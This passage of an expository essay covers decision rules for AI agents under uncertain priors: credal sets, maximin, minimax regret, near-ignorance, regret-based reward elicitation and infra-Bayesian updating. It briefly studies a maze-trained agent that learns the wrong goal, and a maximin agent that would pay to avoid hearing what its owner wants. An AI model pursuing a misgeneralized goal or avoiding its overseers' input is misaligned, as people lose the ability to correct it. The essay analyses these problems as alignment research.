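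A third reply is to apply precaution to every option, including waiting, and choose the one with the least bad worst case. The robot then always has a permitted option. But the leak example shows that its choice can depend on how wide a range of probabilities the designer considers for each risk.

Looking for another option is often the most useful response. Suppose the robot can phone the owner, but the leak does extra damage in the meantime, valued at −5. If she knows what the valve does, the robot closes it when that is harmless and leaves it alone otherwise. Phoning is then worth −5 − 30p, or between −5.3 and −20 over the example's range of p. Phoning is better than waiting for every p in that range, and its worst case is better than that of either other option. Closing the valve immediately is better than phoning only if p is below about 0.07.

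Phoning is a good fallback because it keeps both other options open while the robot learns more. But it works only if the owner answers and knows about the valve. Otherwise the robot still has to choose between the valve and the leak, so its designer must decide beforehand how long it should keep trying and what it should do next.

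## Using a set of priors in place of one

For the unfamiliar valve, the designer gave the robot a range of probabilities with no best guess. More generally, she can give it every prior she thinks is defensible instead of choosing one. The robot then calculates the expected reward of each action under each prior. It also needs a rule for choosing an action when the best action depends on the prior.

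### Why someone might refuse to pick one prior

A single prior is often more exact than the evidence behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of whether the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone may feel that a probability of 0.75 is about right, but nothing she knows favours 0.75 over 0.7497. Such a small difference rarely matters, but the difference between 3 and 5 per cent matters in the shortcut example.

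A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and a coin that nobody has tossed may both get a probability of 50 per cent. Bayesians who use one prior reply that the next toss would change the second probability much more than the first. But the robot may never get any evidence about the terrain. Until it does, if it plans for the average, it treats a well-tested probability of 3 per cent the same as a guess of 3 per cent.

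Many people treat known and unknown odds differently. In an example from Ellsberg (1961), an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite, so no single prior fits both. A set of priors that puts the chance of blue anywhere between 0 and 2/3 can account for both preferences.

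Spreading the probability evenly doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which quantity the designer spreads it over. Suppose the robot would need between 1 and 4 minutes to cross the terrain. If every time in that range is equally likely, it has a 1/3 chance of crossing within 2 minutes. If every speed is equally likely, the chance is 2/3.

### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that an agent uses together in place of a single prior. Each distribution gives every action an expected reward, so the set as a whole gives a range:

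lower expectation = lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set

upper expectation = highest expected reward under any distribution in the set

Suppose the designer can defend any probability of disaster p between 0.01 and 0.20. Crossing is worth 10 − 100p, so its lower expectation is −10 and its upper expectation is 9. The detour is worth 6 under every prior in the set.

When evidence arrives, the robot applies Bayes' rule to each member separately. In an earlier example, a month without footprints was ten times as likely if the owner thought crossing would be a disaster. That evidence would change the range from 1–20 per cent to about 9–71 per cent. The new range is wider, but the decision is easier because every member is now above the 4 per cent threshold and favours the detour.

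The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have a precise prior. If the members agree on an action, the robot can take it. Averaging their opinions would settle any disagreement, but it would also bring back a single prior. An even average over the range from 1 to 20 per cent, for example, gives a prior of 10.5 per cent.

### Three ways to choose

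Maximin picks the action with the highest lower expectation. Here that is the detour, since 6 is better than −10.

Under minimax regret, the robot minimizes the most it could lose by choosing the wrong action. If p is 0.20, crossing is worth −10, which is 16 less than the detour. If p is 0.01, crossing is worth 9, which is 3 more than the detour. The greatest regret is therefore 16 for crossing and 3 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour under this rule too.

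A permissive rule allows any action that is best under at least one prior in the set. Crossing is best under a prior of 0.01 and the detour is best under a prior of 0.20, so the robot may do either.

Maximin and minimax regret can disagree if the terrain might be good. Suppose its expected value could be anywhere between −10 and 40, so crossing is worth between 0 and 50.

| Terrain | Action | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Greatest regret |
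|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or neutral | Cross | −10 | 9 | 16 |
| Harmful or neutral | Detour | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Possibly good | Cross | 0 | 50 | 6 |
| Possibly good | Detour | 6 | 6 | 44 |

Under maximin, the robot still takes the detour, because only the worst expectation counts. Under minimax regret, it crosses, because it would risk losing 6 by crossing but 44 by going round. A permissive rule again allows either route.

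With two actions, minimax regret compares midpoints, so the robot crosses when the midpoint for crossing is above 6. That midpoint is −0.5 in the first case and 25 in the second. An absurdly optimistic prior can therefore do as much damage as an absurdly pessimistic one does under maximin. If one prior in the set gave the terrain an average value of 1,000,000, the robot would cross even if another gave it −100.

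Under minimax regret, the robot's choice can also depend on options it doesn't take. In the second case, suppose a third action is worth 60 if the terrain's expected value is −10, and falls steadily to −100 as that value rises to 40. The greatest regret is then 60 for crossing, 54 for the detour and 150 for the third action, so the robot takes the detour, whereas it would have crossed without the third action.

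A permissive rule makes no such errors, but the designer still has to specify what the robot should do when the rule allows several actions. The rule works well for detecting prior-dominated choices, because it allows more than one action in those cases. The robot can then ask a question or use its fallback.

### Keeping one prior for what evidence can revise

A designer doesn't have to use a set of priors for everything. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, divide the prior into a part that data can revise and a part that data can't. For the robot, the first part covers weights such as those on steps and rugs. The second is the distribution of the terrain's weight given the other weights, which training doesn't change.

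They keep a single prior for the part that data can revise, because its influence fades as data accumulate. For the unrevisable part, they allow every distribution consistent with what the data could reveal. They update each combination to get a set of posteriors, then report the lowest and highest probability of a claim across that set. If the lowest is 60 per cent, the claim is at least 60 per cent likely whichever unrevisable prior someone prefers.

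Using a set of priors sometimes settles a decision despite the ambiguity. Suppose the evidence shows only an upper limit on the terrain's penalty, and the robot is 90 per cent sure that the limit is 2 and 10 per cent sure that it is 20. The average penalty can't exceed 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8. This is less than the 4 that the robot would lose by taking the detour, so it should cross the terrain however the prior distributes probability among penalties below the limit.

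Giacomini and Kitagawa applied the method to a standard economic model of how monetary policy affects output. Economists often restrict such models by assuming only the direction of certain effects. With these assumptions alone, the conclusions of an ordinary Bayesian analysis came largely from the unrevisable prior. Every 90 per cent range they reported for the effects contained zero, including the ranges based on stronger assumptions.

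For terrain that never appeared in training, the evidence sets no limit on the penalty. If the designer allowed every possible penalty, the value of crossing would have no lower bound and the robot would never cross. In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) argue that a single prior and complete ambiguity are extremes that can each misrepresent what a researcher knows. They propose sets of priors that lie between the two.

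### When learning never starts

Evidence can't narrow a set of priors that includes every probability of disaster from 0 to 1, though someone who knows nothing about the terrain might want to use one. Each time the owner steers round her rug, the odds that she is careful rise by a factor of about 7.4. But however many trips she makes, a set this wide includes a prior so low that the updated probability that she is careful is still close to 0, so the range remains 0 to 1.

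Peter Walley, whose 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* did much to develop the subject, proposed near-ignorance as a way out. A near-ignorant set allows any probability for the next observation but is less open-minded about other questions, which lets it learn. The best-known version gives its initial opinions a fixed weight, for example that of two observations. After the robot has inspected n surfaces and found them all harmless, the highest probability that the next one is harmful is

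2 / (n + 2)

This starts at 1 and falls to 2 per cent after 98 surfaces.

However, *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that learning can fail completely when the quantity of interest is hidden and can only be observed imperfectly, as when a doctor judges a patient's health from a test that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the robot's inspections mistake a harmful surface for a harmless one once in a million times. The set includes priors that give a probability as close to 1 as you like to every surface being harmful. Under the most extreme of these, all 98 results are almost certainly mistakes, so the highest probability of harm stays at 1. With an ordinary prior, an error rate this small would make almost no difference.

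This matters for value learning because the true reward is always hidden. In the noisily rational model, any choice could have been a mistake, so a robot that started with a near-ignorant set of priors could watch its owner for years without learning what she wants.

Piatti and colleagues suggest using priors that are weak but stronger than near-ignorance. If the designer restricts the initial probability of "careful" to between 1 and 99 per cent, even the lowest starting value rises to 80 per cent after three trips round the rug and 99.9 per cent after six. But she has to rule out values outside that range without any evidence against them.

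### Asking about what could cost the most

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use minimax regret to decide which questions a system should ask. They give each reward an upper and a lower limit but assign no probabilities to the values between them. The system finds the plan whose greatest possible regret, under any rewards within the limits, is smallest. It then halves the range of a particular reward by asking whether that reward is at least as high as the middle of its range.

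Suppose the terrain's weight is between −100 and 0, so the greatest regret is 96 for crossing and 4 for the detour. If the designer says the weight is below −50, the detour is certainly better and the robot can stop asking. If she says it is higher, the robot asks about −25, then −12.5, and so on. After five answers of "higher", the weight is at least about −3, so crossing is certainly better.

The most successful method chooses what to ask about by multiplying the width of each range by how often the state and action would occur, under both the system's current plan and the rival plan that could outperform it by the most. A robot using this method would ask about the terrain before the colour of the light on its dock, because a mistake about the light could never do much harm.

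Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average the system needed fewer than 100 questions to prove that its plan was the best possible, with about two thirds of the original uncertainty still remaining. In a problem about sharing computing resources between servers, the system asked about 12 per cent of the 900 combinations of state and action, compared with 68 per cent when maximin guided the questions.

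The simulated users always answered correctly, and the true reward was always within the initial limits. Minimax regret also takes much more computation than maximin. A maximin planner can look for the worst reward at each step separately, but regret makes sense only if the same reward applies to the whole plan.

### Training on the situations that matter

A set of distributions can also cover the situations an agent might meet. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to that corner instead of to the cheese.

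Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible score, it may produce this mouse. The same mouse would do badly in a mix of mazes where the cheese is usually elsewhere.

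The alternative is to minimise the greatest expected regret over all possible mixes of mazes, where regret is how far the mouse's score falls short of the best it could achieve. An adversary searches for the mazes with the most regret, and the mouse trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose greatest regret is within 0.01 of the minimum is also within 0.01 of the best possible score on any mix of mazes.

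Choosing regret over maximin matters here because some mazes have no route to the cheese. An adversary that minimised the mouse's reward could pick those mazes every time, and the mouse would learn nothing. In an unsolvable maze, the mouse's regret is zero because no other behaviour would have done better.

The researchers ran three tests, each with a different kind of maze, and varied the share of revealing mazes from 10 per cent down to 0.001 per cent. In two of the tests, ordinary training led to the wrong goal unless about 10 per cent of the mazes were revealing. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough. In the test with cheese in the corner, all the methods based on regret still worked at 1 per cent. The strongest adversary could edit mazes and knew the highest achievable score in each. With this adversary, the mouse learned the right goal in all three tests even when one maze in 100,000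 was revealing.

A real adversary would have to estimate that score. In a harder test with keys and chests, the editing adversary estimated it from the best result so far and did worse than ordinary training, because the mouse rarely got a high score by luck.

The method also assumes that the reward is right in the rare mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail, and cite inverse reward design. If an adversary could add lava to Rob's training map, the reward would still have to reflect whether Alice minds lava. The method therefore does not depend on how common each situation is in training, but it still depends on a prior over rewards.

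### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers think that a rational agent should never use a set of probabilities. In Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the argument starts with two bets on whether it will rain:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both | Win $5 | Win $5 |

You hear about both bets in advance, then receive the offers one after the other. Taking both guarantees $5, so refusing both makes no sense if you care only about money. But suppose your probability of rain ranges from 10 to 80 per cent. Bet A is then worth between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. A permissive rule lets you refuse each bet, so you could end up with nothing.

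A stricter rule can prevent this. For example, you could act on the midpoint of your range, 45 per cent, and accept both bets. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45 per cent, it is also too vague to support a value of exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Minimax regret is open to the same objection, because it gives the same result as the midpoint rule when there are two options.

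Another possible rule requires your second choice to fit your first, so you must take Bet B if you refused Bet A. But when the second offer arrives, Bet B has the same consequences as if you had never been offered Bet A. Elga argues that a bet you have already turned down can't change what it is rational to do now.

Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that his original paper was wrong about maximin. An agent that looks ahead can see that if it accepts Bet A, it will then accept Bet B to guarantee the $5, and that if it refuses A, it will refuse B. It therefore accepts both.

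Others reject the demand itself. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga assumes too much about how a rational agent must handle a sequence of choices. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) argues that we can avoid Elga's conclusion by treating an imprecise probability as a case of vagueness, like the boundary between short and tall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if every decision rule were flawed, a set of probabilities could still correctly describe what someone believes.

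Elga's objection to permissive rules matters more to a designer than his objection to definite ones. A designer's robot has to do something, so she loses little if its rule picks a single action. But a robot that may choose freely each time could turn down a series of jobs that together would certainly have helped.

### Evidence that widens the range

A second objection concerns dilation, in which new evidence widens a range of probabilities. Suppose a friend knows whether the owner minds wet cement. She writes the true answer, "minds" or "doesn't mind", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. She hides which side is heads and tosses the coin. You think the chance that the owner minds is between 10 and 80 per cent.

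Before you look, the probability of heads is exactly 50 per cent. Suppose the coin lands with "minds" facing up, which means heads if the owner does mind and tails if she doesn't. The probability of heads is now anywhere between 10 and 80 per cent. If "doesn't mind" had landed up, it would have been between 20 and 90 per cent. So you could predict before looking that you would become less sure of the probability of heads, whichever side you saw.

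Using a set of priors can give a cautious agent a reason to avoid information. Suppose the agent can bet on heads, to win $10 or lose $8. Before it looks, the bet is worth $1. Whichever side it sees, the bet's lowest expected value across the priors becomes negative, so under maximin the agent would refuse the bet. An agent that foresees this would pay up to $1 not to look. Elga mentions the same general problem with maximin. The problem is serious for a robot that is supposed to ask people what they want, because the robot might prefer not to hear the answer.

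Defenders of credal sets reply that each member of the set has updated correctly. A group of people who disagreed about the cement would also disagree about the coin once they saw which answer was facing up, and none of them would have made a mistake. On this view, the evidence is relevant to heads, but whether it makes heads more or less likely depends on something you don't know. The reply explains why the range widens, but it doesn't remove the incentive to avoid looking. Infra-Bayesianism, a more recent theory built on sets of distributions, changes the updating rule partly to keep an agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans.

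### Where to draw the boundary

A designer who uses a set no longer has to defend 3 per cent against 5 per cent. But she has to decide which priors to leave out, and that can determine the action just as a single prior did. In the original shortcut example, where the terrain is harmful or neutral, small changes to the upper end of the range have these effects:

| Range for p | Maximin | Minimax regret | Permissive rule |
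|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3% | Cross | Cross | Cross |
| 1–6% | Detour | Cross | Either |
| 1–8% | Detour | Detour | Either |

Maximin depends only on the upper end of the range and takes the detour once it exceeds 4 per cent. Minimax regret uses both ends and takes the detour once their sum exceeds 8 per cent. It is hard to see what evidence could show that 6 per cent belongs in the set and 8 per cent doesn't, since the robot has never encountered the terrain. Statisticians also have to choose a set, and *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) describes it as the key input to the method.

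A range can still be easier to defend than a single prior, because people who would never agree on one number may agree that 1 to 20 per cent covers every reasonable view. Both maximin and minimax regret then recommend the detour. But when the possible loss is 10,000, the threshold is only 0.04 per cent. A designer could rarely justify excluding every prior above that, so under maximin her robot would almost always take the detour, including the many times when the terrain was harmless.

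## What infra-Bayesianism adds

Every prior in a set may be wrong about the world, however wide the designer makes the set. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making for agents in this position. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in a series of forum posts in 2020. It uses credal sets and maximin, and adds a new updating rule and proofs about what an agent can learn.

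### When no hypothesis is true

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the first of these posts, Diffractor (Appel's forum name) and Vanessa question the standard assumption that a Bayesian agent's hypotheses include the true environment. An agent can't work out the predictions of a hypothesis more complex than itself. An exact description of the world will always be too complex, because the world contains the agent as well as other people and machines.

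The authors now recommend Brittany Gelb's newer introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. Its first part, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed bias and at first considers every bias equally likely. The flips actually come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After the run of 16 heads, 21 of the 31 flips have been heads, so the agent gives heads a probability of about 67 per cent just before 32 tails in a row. More data never fix this, because the agent's hypotheses don't include anything like the real pattern.

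The problem gets worse if the environment contains a better predictor than the agent. In another of Gelb's examples, Bob can bet on the answer to one of two yes-or-no questions, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. He thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so he expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega, who knows the answers and can predict Bob's bets, chooses the question. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so Omega can make him lose the other three quarters. His average result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of about 48 cents per bet. Bob could avoid this by assuming that his bets influence the answers, but Gelb considers that an odd view of cause and effect. An infra-Bayesian agent considers every way Omega might choose, sees that the worst case is a loss, and refuses to bet.

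One reader replied to Gelb that an agent can sometimes identify a hypothesis without being able to calculate all its predictions. Suppose a machine takes a network and reports either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, or the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the agent can find out which one the machine reports by submitting a network of ten points that are all linked. The result will be 10 in the first case and 1 in the second. The response to this objection was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a set of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn and that also includes an exact description of the universe.

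### Hypotheses that leave things open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every mixture of them. For example, the hypothesis that every second coin flip lands heads is the set of all distributions under which this is certain, whatever probabilities they assign to the other flips. If the agent can act, the hypothesis has one such set for each action. As in maximin, the agent scores a plan by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

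The agent can also assign ordinary prior probabilities to several hypotheses and average the plan's scores across them. It then has probabilities for the hypotheses but none for the possibilities within each one.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe how objects move fairly well, but people are harder to predict and may react to what the robot did earlier. The robot can use a precise model of the objects and a set of possible behaviours for the people. Its hypothesis is true as long as the people's behaviour stays within that set.

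Critics doubt that this removes the original difficulty, because they suspect that a hypothesis detailed enough to guide an agent well would be too complex to use. Gelb's sequence describes one way to reduce the detail, in which an agent merges many states of the world into a few coarse ones and still has guarantees about its performance.

### How updating can undo a plan

In the previous section, the robot updated each member of its credal set separately. Diffractor and Vanessa show how this can lead an agent to abandon a good plan. In their example, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments but has no probability for either. In Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that landed up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 for either answer if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying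 "heads".

| Plan made before the toss | Average in Copy | Average in Reverse Heads | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that landed up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The agent plans to say "tails" whatever happens. It could guarantee 0.625 by sometimes answering at random, but the posts cover only plans without random choices. The coin then lands heads, which was equally likely in both environments, so updating each one separately leaves both in the set. Saying "heads" earns 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" earns 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. If it says "heads", its overall guarantee falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

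The agent has forgotten what its plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which was more in Copy than in Reverse Heads. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps two extra numbers for each member of the set. The weight is the probability that the member gave to what the agent has seen. The constant is the value of the plan in the branches that did not occur, multiplied by their probability:

score of an action = lowest value, over the members, of (weight × expected reward now + constant)

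After heads, the weight is 0.5 in both environments. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have said "tails" and earned 1 in Copy or 0.5 in Reverse Heads, so the constants are 0.5 and 0.25.

| Answer after heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. The full rule also rescales the scores, but this doesn't change which action is best.

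The same rule removes the incentive to avoid information in the wet cement example. The agent would have paid up to $1 not to see which side of a coin landed up, because it knew that seeing it would lead it to refuse a bet worth $1. With the constants included, betting scores $1 whichever side it sees, while refusing scores −$2.20, so the agent still bets and has no reason to avoid seeing the coin. In general, an agent that follows its earlier plan can plan to ignore an answer, so hearing the answer does not make it worse off. A robot that is supposed to ask people what they want needs this property.

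The new rule requires the agent to consider events that it knows did not happen. *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (Hill, 2018) describes a long debate among economists about theories that depart from expected utility. In these theories, sticking to a plan can conflict with ignoring possibilities that are already closed, though people should apparently do both. Someone who has just seen a coin land heads may think that the mistake was her earlier self's. Supporters of the new rule reply that one could say the same about Bayes' rule, which also ties present beliefs to past ones. A designer has a practical reason to side with the earlier self, because she wants the robot to carry out the policy she approved.

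### What an agent can learn

Guarantees about learning usually concern regret. Infra-Bayesian results measure it against the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees:

regret after N rounds = N × (best guaranteed reward per round) − (total reward in the worst case)

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies an agent that chooses an action in each round and observes the outcome. Each action has a fixed set of possible distributions over outcomes, and the agent doesn't know this set. An imaginary opponent picks any distribution from the chosen action's set and can base the choice on everything that has happened so far.

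One of her examples is a system that sets the traffic lights in a small city. Residents make a fixed number of leisure trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. The system sees how many trips people make on each road and calculates its reward, which is minus the time drivers spend waiting. It starts out knowing the formula for the reward but not the average number of trips.

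Kosoy proves that total regret in such problems grows roughly as √N, so quadrupling the number of days halves the limit on the average daily shortfall. The proof assumes that each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of an action, and does so through equations rather than inequalities. It also assumes that the reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply, and that a limited number of parameters describes all the hypotheses. Regret grows only as the logarithm of N if every wrong hypothesis that would lead the agent to a worse action also predicts clearly different outcomes for that action.

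Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to a much wider range of problems, including tasks that take several steps. For a task with H steps, S states and A actions, repeated T times, they prove that some algorithm keeps total regret, apart from logarithmic factors, within a fixed multiple of

H × √(S³ × A × T)

If the task is repeated a thousand times as many times, this limit on the average shortfall falls about 32-fold, compared with tenfold under the best earlier result. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could do as well.

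To make predictions, the algorithm runs an imaginary betting market with a bettor for each hypothesis. A bettor whose hypothesis is true profits whenever the market's predictions stray far from it. Since the bettors' total wealth is fixed, the predictions can't stay far off for long. But these bettors alone don't prevent all overestimates. If the true hypothesis is that an action's reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits when rewards are lower than predicted.

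In the general framework, the agent knows the reward function and calculates its reward from its action and what it observes. In the multi-step version, it may not know a step's reward beforehand, but it sees the reward afterwards. The true environment must also satisfy at least one hypothesis. This is much weaker than requiring an exact description of the world, but someone still has to choose hypotheses that meet the requirement.

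### When the reward itself is unknown

The coin behaves the same way in Copy and Reverse Heads. Only the payments differ, so the example already involves an unknown reward, and the updating rule works without changes. A robot could likewise put the candidate rewards in a set and keep a weight and a constant for each. It would have to calculate each constant separately, because the value of a branch that did not occur depends on which candidate is true. It would also need to put the candidates on a common scale, as the IRD robot did by choosing a reference point. Appel and Kosoy avoid the scaling problem by using a single reward function with values between 0 and 1.

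Learning is a bigger problem. Return to the shortcut example and suppose the robot never finds out whether its designer minds it crossing the terrain. Under one hypothesis crossing is worth 10, and under the other it is worth −90. The detour is worth 6 under both. The robot's observations are the same in either case, so its behaviour is too. If it crosses on a share x of its trips, its average regret is

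4 × (1 − x) if the terrain is harmless, and 96 × x if it is a disaster

The larger of these is smallest when x is 4 per cent, when it equals 3.84 per trip. No algorithm can bring the average regret towards zero under both hypotheses, however many trips the robot makes.

Kosoy's own algorithm would do badly here if a designer applied it outside its assumptions. It is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic between them, so it acts on whichever remaining hypothesis has the highest guaranteed reward, and switches once the outcomes have ruled out enough possibilities. This works well for learning about traffic lights, but a robot using it would cross the terrain because crossing is worth 10 under the harmless hypothesis, and would keep crossing because nothing it saw would count against that hypothesis. In both Kosoy's bandits and Appel and Kosoy's repeated tasks, each round starts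 afresh, so the agent can recover from a bad choice, which might not be possible with real lava.

The designer could include the owner's reaction among the robot's observations and calculate a reward from it. The theorems might then apply, but the robot would be maximising a proxy again.

She could also combine the two hypotheses into one that leaves the terrain's value open between −100 and 0. The robot then always takes the detour and has no regret, because the detour's 6 is the most that the combined hypothesis guarantees. If the terrain is harmless, the robot loses 4 on every trip, but this doesn't violate the guarantee.

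A hypothesis of this kind could still help with misspecification. When Rob measured only colours, every candidate that fit his training gave lava a higher value than the target. A hypothesis that fixed the values of dirt, grass and the target but left everything else open would at least not exclude the truth. But Kosoy warns that hypotheses that give only a lower or upper limit on the average reward often lead to poor guarantees when the reward is the only feedback.

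In their 2021 interview, Filan raised a possible link between infra-Bayesianism and inverse reward design, and Hadfield-Menell agreed there might be one, but they did not establish it. The guarantees in Kosoy's thesis and in Appel and Kosoy's paper do not cover a reward that the agent can neither calculate nor observe.

Giving probabilities to several hypotheses makes the agent less cautious than a planner that considers only the worst case across all of them. Suppose the agent gives 5 per cent to a hypothesis under which a meteor may destroy everything, whatever the agent does. Every action scores the same under that hypothesis, so the agent can ignore it and choose by the others. The robot can't ignore the possible danger of the terrain in this way, because the detour avoids it. If the robot gives probability q to the hypothesis that leaves the terrain's value open, and the rest to the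 hypothesis that the terrain is harmless, it crosses when q is below 4 per cent, the same threshold as with a single prior.
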